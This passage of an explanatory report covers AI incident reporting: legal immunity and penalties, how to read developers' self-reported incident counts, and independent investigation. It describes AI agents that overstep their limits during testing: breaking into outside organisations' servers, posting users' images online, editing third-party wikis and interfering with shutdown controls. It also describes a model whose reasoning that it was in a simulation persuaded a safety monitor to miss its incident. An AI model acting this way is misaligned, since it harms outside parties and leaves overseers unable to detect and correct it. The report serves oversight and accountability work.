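The EU protects even people who are legally required to report. Under Article 16 of Regulation 376/2014, member states must not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent violations that they learned of only through a report. This protection is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still be able to act. Authorities cannot use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against its author or anyone it mentions, and employers cannot penalise those people because of it.

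These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The regulation calls this balance "just culture" and requires each organisation to consult staff representatives and write internal rules for applying it.

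Under a rule like this, the on-call staff at OpenAI who let the June 27 run continue would probably keep their protection, because they had looked into the alert and made a judgement. A manager who switched off monitoring to avoid finding incidents would probably lose it.

### CIRCIA's limits on using a report

CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, gives similar protection to companies. Section 681e of Title 6 of the U.S. Code limits the use of a report in several ways:

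- Federal, state and local governments cannot regulate or penalise the company using information they obtained solely from the report. A regulator can do so only if it lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA.
- Nobody can sue the company merely for submitting the report.
- Courts and regulators cannot admit the report as evidence or order its disclosure in litigation. This also covers drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report.
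- The report is exempt from freedom of information requests, and submitting it does not waive legal privilege.

The company's ordinary records have no such protection. A plaintiff who cannot obtain the report to CISA can still demand the server logs and the engineers' messages from the night of the incident. Prosecutors can use a report to investigate a crime arising from the incident, but they cannot put it before a jury.

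A company that stays silent loses much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and, if the answer is inadequate, issue a subpoena. If the subpoenaed material suggests grounds for enforcement or prosecution, CISA can pass it to a regulator or the Justice Department, which can use it for that purpose. The statute sets no fine for failing to report, but a court can punish a company that defies the subpoena.

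### What protects an AI developer's report

AI law gives developers much less protection for reporting. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but has no equivalent of section 91.25. The Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to other state agencies, and nothing in the act stops the Attorney General from using it in a lawsuit. The October federal guidance cannot grant immunity because it is voluntary advice.

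A developer could get some protection by reporting voluntarily to CISA, because section 681c extends CIRCIA's safeguards to voluntary reports of cyber incidents. An agent's break-in at another company should qualify as a cyber incident. But the guidance directs voluntary reports of control incidents to NIST and the NSA, while CIRCIA protects reports made to CISA. A developer that followed the guidance might therefore have less protection than one that reported to CISA instead.

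Legal privilege may protect a lawyer's analysis, but it generally does not protect the underlying facts. A US company has no constitutional right against self-incrimination, though its employees do. A public disclosure, such as a Form 8-K or a blog post, has no confidentiality protection.

Legal protection would not stop someone from stealing the reports. Pustozerova and colleagues record experts' concerns about leaks of sensitive data and attacks on the reporting systems. An office that collected detailed accounts of how agents escape their sandboxes would be an attractive target for attackers.

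### How far the aviation analogy holds

NASA's system works partly because there are so many pilots. Once NASA removes the name, airline and date from a report about a misread altitude, thousands of people could have written it. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and a description of a swarm of agents using an internal software store as a message board would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the subject. An AI incident reporting system would therefore have to keep reports confidential by restricting who can read them.

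A pilot may be the only person who knows why she misread an instruction, and without some protection she may never tell anyone. An AI developer has logs that a regulator can demand, so the public gains less from offering the company immunity in exchange for facts. Immunity could still get the public a candid explanation of why staff ignored an alert, which the logs may not show.

The NASA system excludes accidents, and the closest equivalent in AI testing is an intrusion that harms an outside organisation, so its protection would not have covered the worst of the 2026 cases. The system would better suit warning signs, such as the misuse of Artifactory in June. Its 10-day limit would also rule out some slow reports. If companies had been given 10 days from discovery to notify affected organisations, Anthropic would have met the limit in the Philadelphia case and OpenAI would have missed it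 in the Medicare case.

Aviation has a closer precedent for a company reporting on itself. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline can report its own violation to the FAA. The FAA will ordinarily send a letter of correction instead of imposing a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and carries out an agreed fix. This gives the airline a reason to look for violations, since it loses the benefit if the FAA finds them first.

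A similar programme for AI developers would need a regulator that could promise not to punish them. The FAA can make that promise about its own rules, but it cannot stop an injured passenger from suing. An AI regulator would likewise have no power over shareholders, foreign governments or customers considering a rival's product. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of employees. AI testing could also have a NASA-style channel for individual engineers and a conditional one for companies. NASA (2021) has presented its model as one that other fields, including cybersecurity, could adapt.

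### Protection for employees

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send updates at least monthly to the person who made the report.

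The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who noticed odd traffic might not qualify. The high threshold for catastrophic risk also limits the protection. The OpenAI employees who said executives pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki site would have struggled to show a danger to more than 50 people. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, might have protected them better. It covers any employee who reports a reasonably suspected violation of law to a government agency, but not one who reports it to a newspaper.

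The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. It would protect reports of a developer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act.

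These protections also matter to California's case. The Attorney General's office has invited anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Penalties in earlier cases

The best-known US prosecution concerned a 2016 breach at Uber. Hackers copied data on about 57 million riders and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, learned of the new breach ten days after testifying to the FTC. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding security researchers and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

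In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agent has broken into a server probably could not make the entry lawful by getting the owner to agree to it later.

The Dutch privacy regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a data breach 22 days after the GDPR's 72-hour deadline. The company learned on January 13, 2019 that criminals had obtained customer data through hotels in the United Arab Emirates, but it did not tell the regulator until February 7. The breach affected 4,109 people, so the fine came to about €116 per person, or €21,600 for each day of delay.

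| Company or person | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Sullivan, Uber | Hid the 2016 breach from the FTC | Three years' probation and a $50,000 fine |
| Uber | Failed to tell drivers and riders for about a year | $148 million settlement with the states |
| Booking.com | Notified the regulator 22 days late | €475,000 fine |
| Unisys | Called cyber risks hypothetical after two intrusions | $4 million SEC settlement |
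| Avaya | Disclosed access to some email but not to at least 145 shared files | $1 million SEC settlement |
| Check Point | Described a known intrusion only in generic terms | $995,000 SEC settlement |
| Mimecast | Left out what code and how many encrypted credentials the intruder took | $990,000 SEC settlement |
| SolarWinds | Allegedly misled investors about its security | SEC dropped the case; no penalty |

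The SEC announced the settlements with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast in October 2024. All four companies had intrusions linked to compromised SolarWinds software, and none admitted the SEC's findings. The Mimecast case is the most similar to Anthropic's July post, which left out the deletion of records. Anthropic was not a listed company at the time, so the comparison only suggests how the SEC might once have treated a similar omission.

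The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself mostly failed. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those over the company's incomplete announcements soon after the attack, but allowed fraud claims over a confident statement about security practices that was on its website before the attack. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring the same claims again. Developers could reasonably conclude that a cautious early notice carries less legal risk than it appears to, and that boasting about testing safeguards carries more.

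### Maximum penalties under AI laws

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must also report these incidents, but they do not face this penalty.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the limits at $10 million and $30 million.

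The EU AI Act sets much higher limits than California does. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which equals the maximum Californian fine roughly every 16 minutes. Three percent of the revenue from those six months alone would be about $490 million.

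### The FTC and California inquiries

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for information in mid-October, about two weeks after confirming its investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages, and Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover marketing material as well as security incidents. The FTC also plans to question senior executives.

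Those demands appear to be the FTC's latest public step as of December 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It would more likely seek an order requiring better safeguards, and could seek penalties if the company violated that order.

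State investigations have moved faster. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a group of 15 states asked OpenAI to explain the Hugging Face intrusion. Alabama, one of the 15, announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

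California's lawsuit is also partly about how OpenAI responded to that investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. The two sides also give different accounts of the July discovery. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI credits its own staff with finding the stolen credentials.

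California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. It could count far more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations by December.

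Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the evidence OpenAI must hand over in the lawsuit could give a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautions that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

### Do immunity and penalties increase reporting?

Some of the most striking evidence for protecting people who report comes from Denmark, where a 2001 law gave aviation staff confidentiality and immunity for most of the incidents they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, records that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so it is unclear what immunity would have achieved alone. Controllers may have needed both the immunity and the threat of a penalty.

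People also report readily when they have little to fear. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's database, although US law generally does not require reporting. Pilots have little reason to fear blame for these collisions, but an engineer who left a test machine connected to the internet has more to lose by reporting it.

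The case for harsh punishment rests more on opinion. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African research company World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that only serious consequences such as jail would work. Sullivan's conviction may well have made security chiefs more careful about what they tell investigators, but there is no good measure of whether it made companies report more incidents.

For a listed company, the fall in its share price can cost far more than the fine. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share values fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and 3.6% after the withheld ones.

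On those figures, a developer worth $100 billion would lose $700 million by disclosing an incident, or $3.6 billion if someone else exposed it. Based on these losses alone, staying silent would have the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure was below about 19%. California's $1 million fine would barely change that threshold. A $600 million EU fine, the maximum for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, would lower it to about 17%. The calculation is rough, because companies tended to withhold the more serious attacks and the study covered companies that were attacked, not those where attacks originated.

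The chance of exposure can be very low in AI testing, because affected organisations may never notice the intrusion. If the chance were 10%, the developer in this example would do better financially by staying silent, even with the full EU fine, whereas at 30% it would do better by disclosing, even with no fine.

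## How to read self-reported incident counts

AI developers control most of the numbers that outsiders use to judge them, and they can gain by staying silent. In 2026 Anthropic counted four intrusions by its models into outside systems, and OpenAI counted 53 user images that its agents had posted online. Both counts are self-reported, meaning that the company that caused the incidents also found, classified and published them. A self-reported count depends on how often the company's agents misbehaved, how hard the company looked for incidents, and how much it chose to disclose.

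### From events to published numbers

An event enters a published count only if someone detects it, recognises it as reportable and then reports it. On average:

published count = true number of events × chance of detection × chance of recognition × chance of reporting

Each chance applies only to the events that got through the previous step. The 2026 cases include failures at every step. Anthropic did not detect the January intrusion until August. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the June 27 alert but did not treat it as serious. OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over a German wiki but did not disclose this for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that the field had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour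 that departs from what the developer intended). Without a standard, the last two chances can change whenever a company changes its mind about what to report.

The next table covers two years at an invented developer. In the second year, the developer buys better monitoring, trains its staff to recognise incidents and adopts a more open policy.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 100,000 | 200,000 |
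| True incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Detected | 200 (20%) | 200 (40%) |
| Recognised as reportable | 120 (60% of those detected) | 150 (75%) |
| Published | 60 (50% of those recognised) | 120 (80%) |
| Published incidents per 1,000 runs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| True incidents per 1,000 runs | 10 | 2.5 |

Published incidents doubled while true incidents halved. Dividing by the number of runs corrects for the growth in testing but not for the changes in monitoring and openness, so the published rate stayed flat in a year when the true rate fell by three-quarters. Reports probably also grew much faster than actual incidents in Denmark, where air traffic controllers' reports rose from 15 to 980 in a year after the law on immunity changed.

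Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, make the same argument about public databases of AI incidents. A rise in reports may come from more harm per use, more use, or more attention. They studied self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven. There is no equivalent of mileage for deepfakes, so they used the best substitute they found, the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that users had given eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, halving each star's weight every 24 months. They admit that such measures are imperfect, and this one is a very indirect measure of the number of fake videos.

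### Pilots' reports, flight recordings and silent victims

NASA warns that the reports it releases from its Aviation Safety Reporting System have not been corroborated by NASA, the FAA or the NTSB. It also warns that the number of reports about a problem cannot show how common the problem is, because people choose whether to file. At best, the number is a minimum. For example, if 300 accurate reports each describe a different altitude mistake, pilots made at least 300 such mistakes.

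Flight data monitoring avoids much of this difficulty, because it does not depend on the crew reporting anything and the airline knows how many flights it checked. Airlines need pilots' reports as well, because they often explain why a crew approached the runway too fast, which a recording seldom does.

The NTSB also used tracking data to count close encounters near Washington's Reagan airport, where an Army helicopter and an airliner collided on January 29, 2025, killing 67 people. In a report that March, the agency examined 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. It found 15,214 times when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other, about one for every 62 take-offs and landings. On 85 occasions they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, about one for every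 11,100. The first count is 179 times the second because it uses wider distances, so neither number means much without its definition. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that the FAA could have used the data at any time to see that it had a problem.

The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a count taken from network logs, such as the number of connections from a test machine to addresses outside the approved list. This count would not depend on anyone's view of whether the agent had misbehaved. It would include many harmless connections, just as the 15,214 encounters included many that raised no concern, so the developer could publish a stricter count next to it.

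One ransomware case provides a rare measurement of how many victims don't report attacks. The FBI spent about seven months inside the network of a gang called Hive, so it could see whom the gang attacked even if the victims didn't report it. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. At that rate, there would be five times as many attacks as reports, although one gang's victims may not be typical.

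The missing cases may also be worse than the published ones, as Amir, Levi and Livne found in their study of share prices. They estimated that managers disclosed an attack once investors already put the chance of one at about 40%. Ransomware victims at least know about the attack, because the attacker demands money. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed anything, so those incidents could be counted only through Anthropic's own search.

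### Anthropic's four incidents

In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. Four runs attacked the same company and were counted as one incident, so the three incidents involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Readers could easily mistake either figure for the chance that a Claude model will attack an outside organisation's server.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude "could have obtained internet access", in Anthropic's words. That is a sensible group to search, but it probably includes many runs with no working connection, where this kind of incident could not have happened. If only 1,000 of the runs had a working connection, the rate among those would be six in 1,000, about 141 times the published figure. Outsiders would most like to know how often a model attacks real systems when someone has left the internet on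 by mistake, and they can't work that out from the July numbers.

The group was also incomplete. Anthropic explained in September that the first search used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts. The agent missed a batch that also had internet access, and that batch included the January intrusion. Anthropic's summary refers to the batch as "a set of transcripts" without giving its size, so readers cannot add it to the denominator and calculate a new rate.

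Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 even though the number of known incidents rose. The new pool included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, as well as training tasks and logs from subagents (helper agents that do part of a larger job). Few of these can have involved an instruction to attack anything. One run may also produce several transcripts, so the two denominators are counts of slightly different things.

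Screening also adds uncertainty. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, and Anthropic's tests give some reason to doubt a model's reliability in that role. The company tested new monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning after a run, on the known incidents. They missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor. The transcript search did find that case again, but it might have missed a less dramatic one with equally persuasive reasoning.

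Searching a model's reasoning for doubts would also be a poor way to find incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that, in the January case, the model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%.

The definition of an incident affects the count as much as the search does. Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The research model that scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company and the malicious package that ran on 15 systems therefore each added one to the total. Scans and failed attempts added nothing. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also allowed for milder cases outside the count, and in October Anthropic published several, including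 the false police tip and the visa applications. The September count was correct under its own definition, but that definition was narrower than many readers would have assumed.

The UK AI Security Institute's figure has a much more informative denominator, because every one of its 122 runs could have gone wrong. Its agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of them, or 8.2%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate per run. That percentage is meaningful for the institute's test, but Eurasia Review cautions against treating it as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had left internet access on and disabled some safeguards. The institute also counted unauthorised actions short of a break-in, 19 in all. The sample is small, and if the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 4.5% to 14.4%.

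A rate per run also doesn't account for how long each run lasted. An agent that works for 34 hours, like the one in Anthropic's longest incident, has far more opportunity to stray from its task than one that finishes in five minutes. Aviation statisticians account for duration by publishing rates per flight hour as well as per departure. Developers could publish rates per hour of agent activity as well.

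### OpenAI's shifting totals

OpenAI has not published one overall count with a denominator. Instead, several numbers circulated in the autumn of 2026, each with a different unit.

| Number | What it counted |
|---|---|
| 6 | Individual reports that OpenAI published in September |
| About 24 | Incidents of undesirable behaviour identified by mid-September |
| 53 | User-provided images that agents posted to image-hosting sites |
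| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, as it told California's Attorney General |
| Tens of thousands | Incidents under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers together |

Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* attributes the figure of about two dozen to an unnamed person cited by Reuters. The count kept rising as staff went through the logs, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. A count published partway through such a review mostly reflects how much of the logs staff have checked.

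On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted images that ChatGPT users had uploaded to the service on outside sites as unlisted links, and it also disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). OpenAI had removed names and other identifying details from the images before using them for training and testing. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company's count as "53 instances to date".

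Each of OpenAI's 53 instances is apparently one image, which makes the figure hard to compare with Anthropic's four. One agent could have posted a dozen images during one task, and one user could have supplied several of them, so the number of people affected might be well below 53. OpenAI says it cannot trace the images back to find out. It did not disclose when the agents posted them, so outsiders cannot tell how long the leak lasted. It also declined to explain how it had established that the images came from users. Finally, it gave no denominator, although the number of user images available to agents would have been an obvious one.

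"Tens of thousands" attracted the most attention but is the weakest of these numbers. It comes from unnamed sources in an Axios report, and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* notes that it includes some ordinary internal tests in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The figure seems closer to a count of alerts awaiting review than of break-ins. The gap between it and the few dozen published cases does not show that the companies are hiding the rest, but it does suggest that incident counts depend heavily on how the companies themselves sort the alerts.

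Outsiders have found cases that OpenAI had not published. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had traced its agents to at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July. At Vanderbilt University, they requested a single web address tens of thousands of times. Vanderbilt is one case in a count of websites, but its total in a count of requests would be far larger than any other number in the table. Sydney Von Arx's research group had a tally of 23 previously unreported sites, and the Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman quote her as saying, "We have no idea how much is out there."

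### Why outside ledgers disagree

Several organisations keep their own incident lists. These do not rely on developers' classifications, but they are mostly limited to incidents that somebody has made public.

| Tally | Size | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Security's ledger | 59 incidents | July 2025 to September 2026 | Publicly reported harmful actions by agents that the operator did not intend |
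| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 incidents | Since 2022 | Incidents involving autonomous agents |
| Orca AI Incident Archive | 354 records | December 2024 to September 2026 | Security events involving agents, plus research, policy news and software flaws |
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 incidents | All years, as of October 2025 | Alleged harm or near-harm involving any AI system |

The Vienna database, which ITWeb describes, covers more than three times as long a period as Manifold's ledger but has about half as many incidents. The difference must come from what each counts as an incident or how thoroughly its compilers search. Both include intrusions, and the Vienna database also includes unauthorised financial transactions and agents interfering with shutdown controls.

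An archive can hold far more records than confirmed cases of harm. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the Orca archive's 354 records include 85 pieces of research and 70 policy items. Only 127 records involve confirmed harm, and 25 concern agents running out of control. The archive has 121 records for 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026, with more in September than in any other month. The developers also published many of their own cases in September, so the increase is partly an increase in disclosure.

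The AI Incident Database calls its initial collection "intentionally broad", and includes both a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading program that caused a market crash. The database relies heavily on the press, and Abraham and colleagues warn that this leaves out minor events and favours famous ones. They found only 75 self-driving car incidents in it over 128 months, and an average delay of 170 days before an incident was reported.

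People quoting the database can also confuse incidents with reports, since several reports may describe the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports of 815 incidents. It shows two separate news reports of one of these incidents, in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent.

Other lists have stricter entry rules. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* sets aside anything Enkrypt AI cannot verify and gives each event one permanent record, so OpenAI's 53 images would probably be a single entry. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour but includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. METR cautions that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

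Manifold sells security for AI agents, and Enkrypt AI and the companies behind the Orca archive are also vendors. All of them benefit if the danger looks large, which is a reason to check their definitions but not to dismiss their lists, since readers can look up publicly reported incidents.

IT Brew reported that Manifold found a median of 70 days between an incident and its disclosure. The typical delay for all incidents is probably longer, because Manifold's ledger included only those disclosed by October 30. An incident on September 1, for example, could be included only if it was disclosed within 59 days. Incidents disclosed after the cutoff will be added later, but those that are never disclosed will remain missing.

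### What a clean search can prove

If an auditor reads a random sample of n transcripts and finds no incident, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If every transcript has the same chance p of containing an incident, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n.

If an auditor finds no incidents in a random sample of 3,000 transcripts, the incident rate is probably below one in 1,000. A pool of 481 million transcripts could still contain up to 481,000 incidents. To show that the pool contained fewer than 100, the auditor would need to find none in a random sample of about 14.4 million, and would have to recognise any incident that was there. If the auditor overlooked half of all incidents, the sample would need to be twice as large.

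The same reasoning is more useful for testing the search itself. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it misses few. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time. The rule of three is too rough for so few incidents, and the exact 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. Anthropic also designed the search knowing what these incidents looked like. A better test would be to plant 300 realistic artificial incidents in the logs without telling the searchers. If they found every one, the miss rate for incidents of that kind would probably be below 1%.

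This assumes that transcripts are independent and equally risky, and Anthropic's were neither. One partner built all four evaluations involved, and four of the seven attacking runs were repeats of the same test against the same company. A million clean transcripts from properly sealed tests would add almost nothing to what is known about that partner's tests.

### Comparing two searches

Two teams that search the same logs separately can estimate the total number of incidents by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

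Say team A finds 40 incidents, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. Team A found 12 of team B's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the incidents, the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. In general, the estimated total is team A's count × team B's count ÷ the number on both lists. The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so neither team has found the other 42 or so.

The estimate depends on four assumptions:

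- The searches are independent, so that finding an incident in one does not affect the chance of finding it in the other.
- All incidents are equally easy to find.
- The set of incidents stays the same between the searches.
- The teams can tell when two entries describe the same incident.

AI logs would fit all four assumptions poorly. The most damaging problem is probably that some incidents are much more obvious than others. If there are 50 obvious incidents and 200 subtle ones, and two teams each find 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, each team finds 60, with 34 in common on average. The formula then estimates a total of about 106, when the true total is 250. Two searches that use similar AI models to read the transcripts could easily miss the same incidents in this way, making the estimate too low and falsely reassuring.

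Anthropic's July search found three incidents, and its wider search found those three and one more, so the formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4. This does not prove that no incidents are missing, because the people who ran the wider search already knew about all four, and the July search had never looked at the batch containing the January intrusion. METR's investigation would come closer to a real second search if METR compiled its own list before seeing Anthropic's.

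Von Arx's group had 23 sites and another researcher had at least 10, but those counts alone are not enough to estimate how many websites OpenAI's agents reached. An estimate would require knowing how many sites are on both lists. The lists would also have to come from separate searches, and the group's tally of credible finds may well include the other researcher's. OpenAI has had most of the 53 images taken down, so an outside team searching the hosting sites now could not find them again and would need OpenAI's logs.

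### What a usable count must state

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations for what an incident report should include and what developers should keep for investigators who ask. Counts could follow the same division. The developer would keep the transcripts and the search software, and would publish:

- the unit (incident, run, image, website or affected organisation), and the rule for merging related events
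- the definition of an incident, including any minimum severity
- the dates of the events, and the date on which the count closed
- the activity searched, in runs and in hours, with how the developer selected it and what it left out
- how many of those runs could have produced an incident of this kind
- the search method, and the share of planted incidents that it missed
- how many cases the search flagged, how many a person read, and why the reviewers dismissed the rest
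- who first noticed each incident: the developer, the affected organisation or someone else
- every change since the previous count, with the reason

Anthropic's September account covers perhaps half of this. It gives the number of incidents and runs, describes both searches and reports what the first one missed, but it omits a measured miss rate for the search and the number of runs with an open connection. OpenAI's count of images has a unit and a closing date, but lacks the dates of the uploads and the number of tasks involved. These could be added in a few lines without exposing anyone's photograph.

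## Independent investigation and audit of incident reports

A developer could publish all of those details about its counts and still be wrong, and readers could not tell because only its own staff have seen the transcripts. Outsiders can rely on an account of an incident when someone with no stake in the outcome has chosen what to examine, worked from the original records and published conclusions that the company could not rewrite. Air accident investigators in the United States come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The outside researchers who examined AI incidents in 2026 worked under much tighter limits.

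### How the NTSB investigates

The FAA, which is part of the Department of Transportation, writes aviation rules and punishes violations. The NTSB investigates accidents and has neither of those powers. A 1974 law separated it from the department because an accident investigator may have to criticise the regulator. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses, and it ends an investigation by recommending changes, which the department must answer but does not have to adopt.

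Part 830 requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Evidence can still be lost, as it was in January 2024 after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the audio of the accident.

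The NTSB also depends on the companies involved, because they know their own equipment best. Under its party system, it invites organisations whose staff or products played a part in the accident, such as the airline and the engine manufacturer, to supply technical specialists. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. The specialists work in groups led by NTSB investigators to help establish the facts, and their employers may submit proposed findings. The NTSB's staff then write the analysis, and its board members vote on the probable cause.

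A party that tries to shape the public account can lose its privileges. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave journalists unreleased details about the Alaska Airlines accident and offered its own view of the causes. Boeing remained a party to the investigation. An obvious weakness of this system is that a manufacturer facing large damages claims also helps collect the evidence.

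Federal law reduces that risk slightly by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. Section 1154 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in these suits. The NTSB's regulations distinguish that report from its investigators' factual reports, which courts can admit. An injured passenger's lawyers can therefore use the recorded altitudes and maintenance history, but they need their own experts to argue what caused the crash. CIRCIA gives similar protection to a company's own report rather than to an outsider's conclusions.

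### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, cybersecurity's nearest equivalent to the NTSB, lasted just under three years. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were federal officials and private security specialists who kept their ordinary jobs. Biden's order had asked the board to start with the SolarWinds compromise, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

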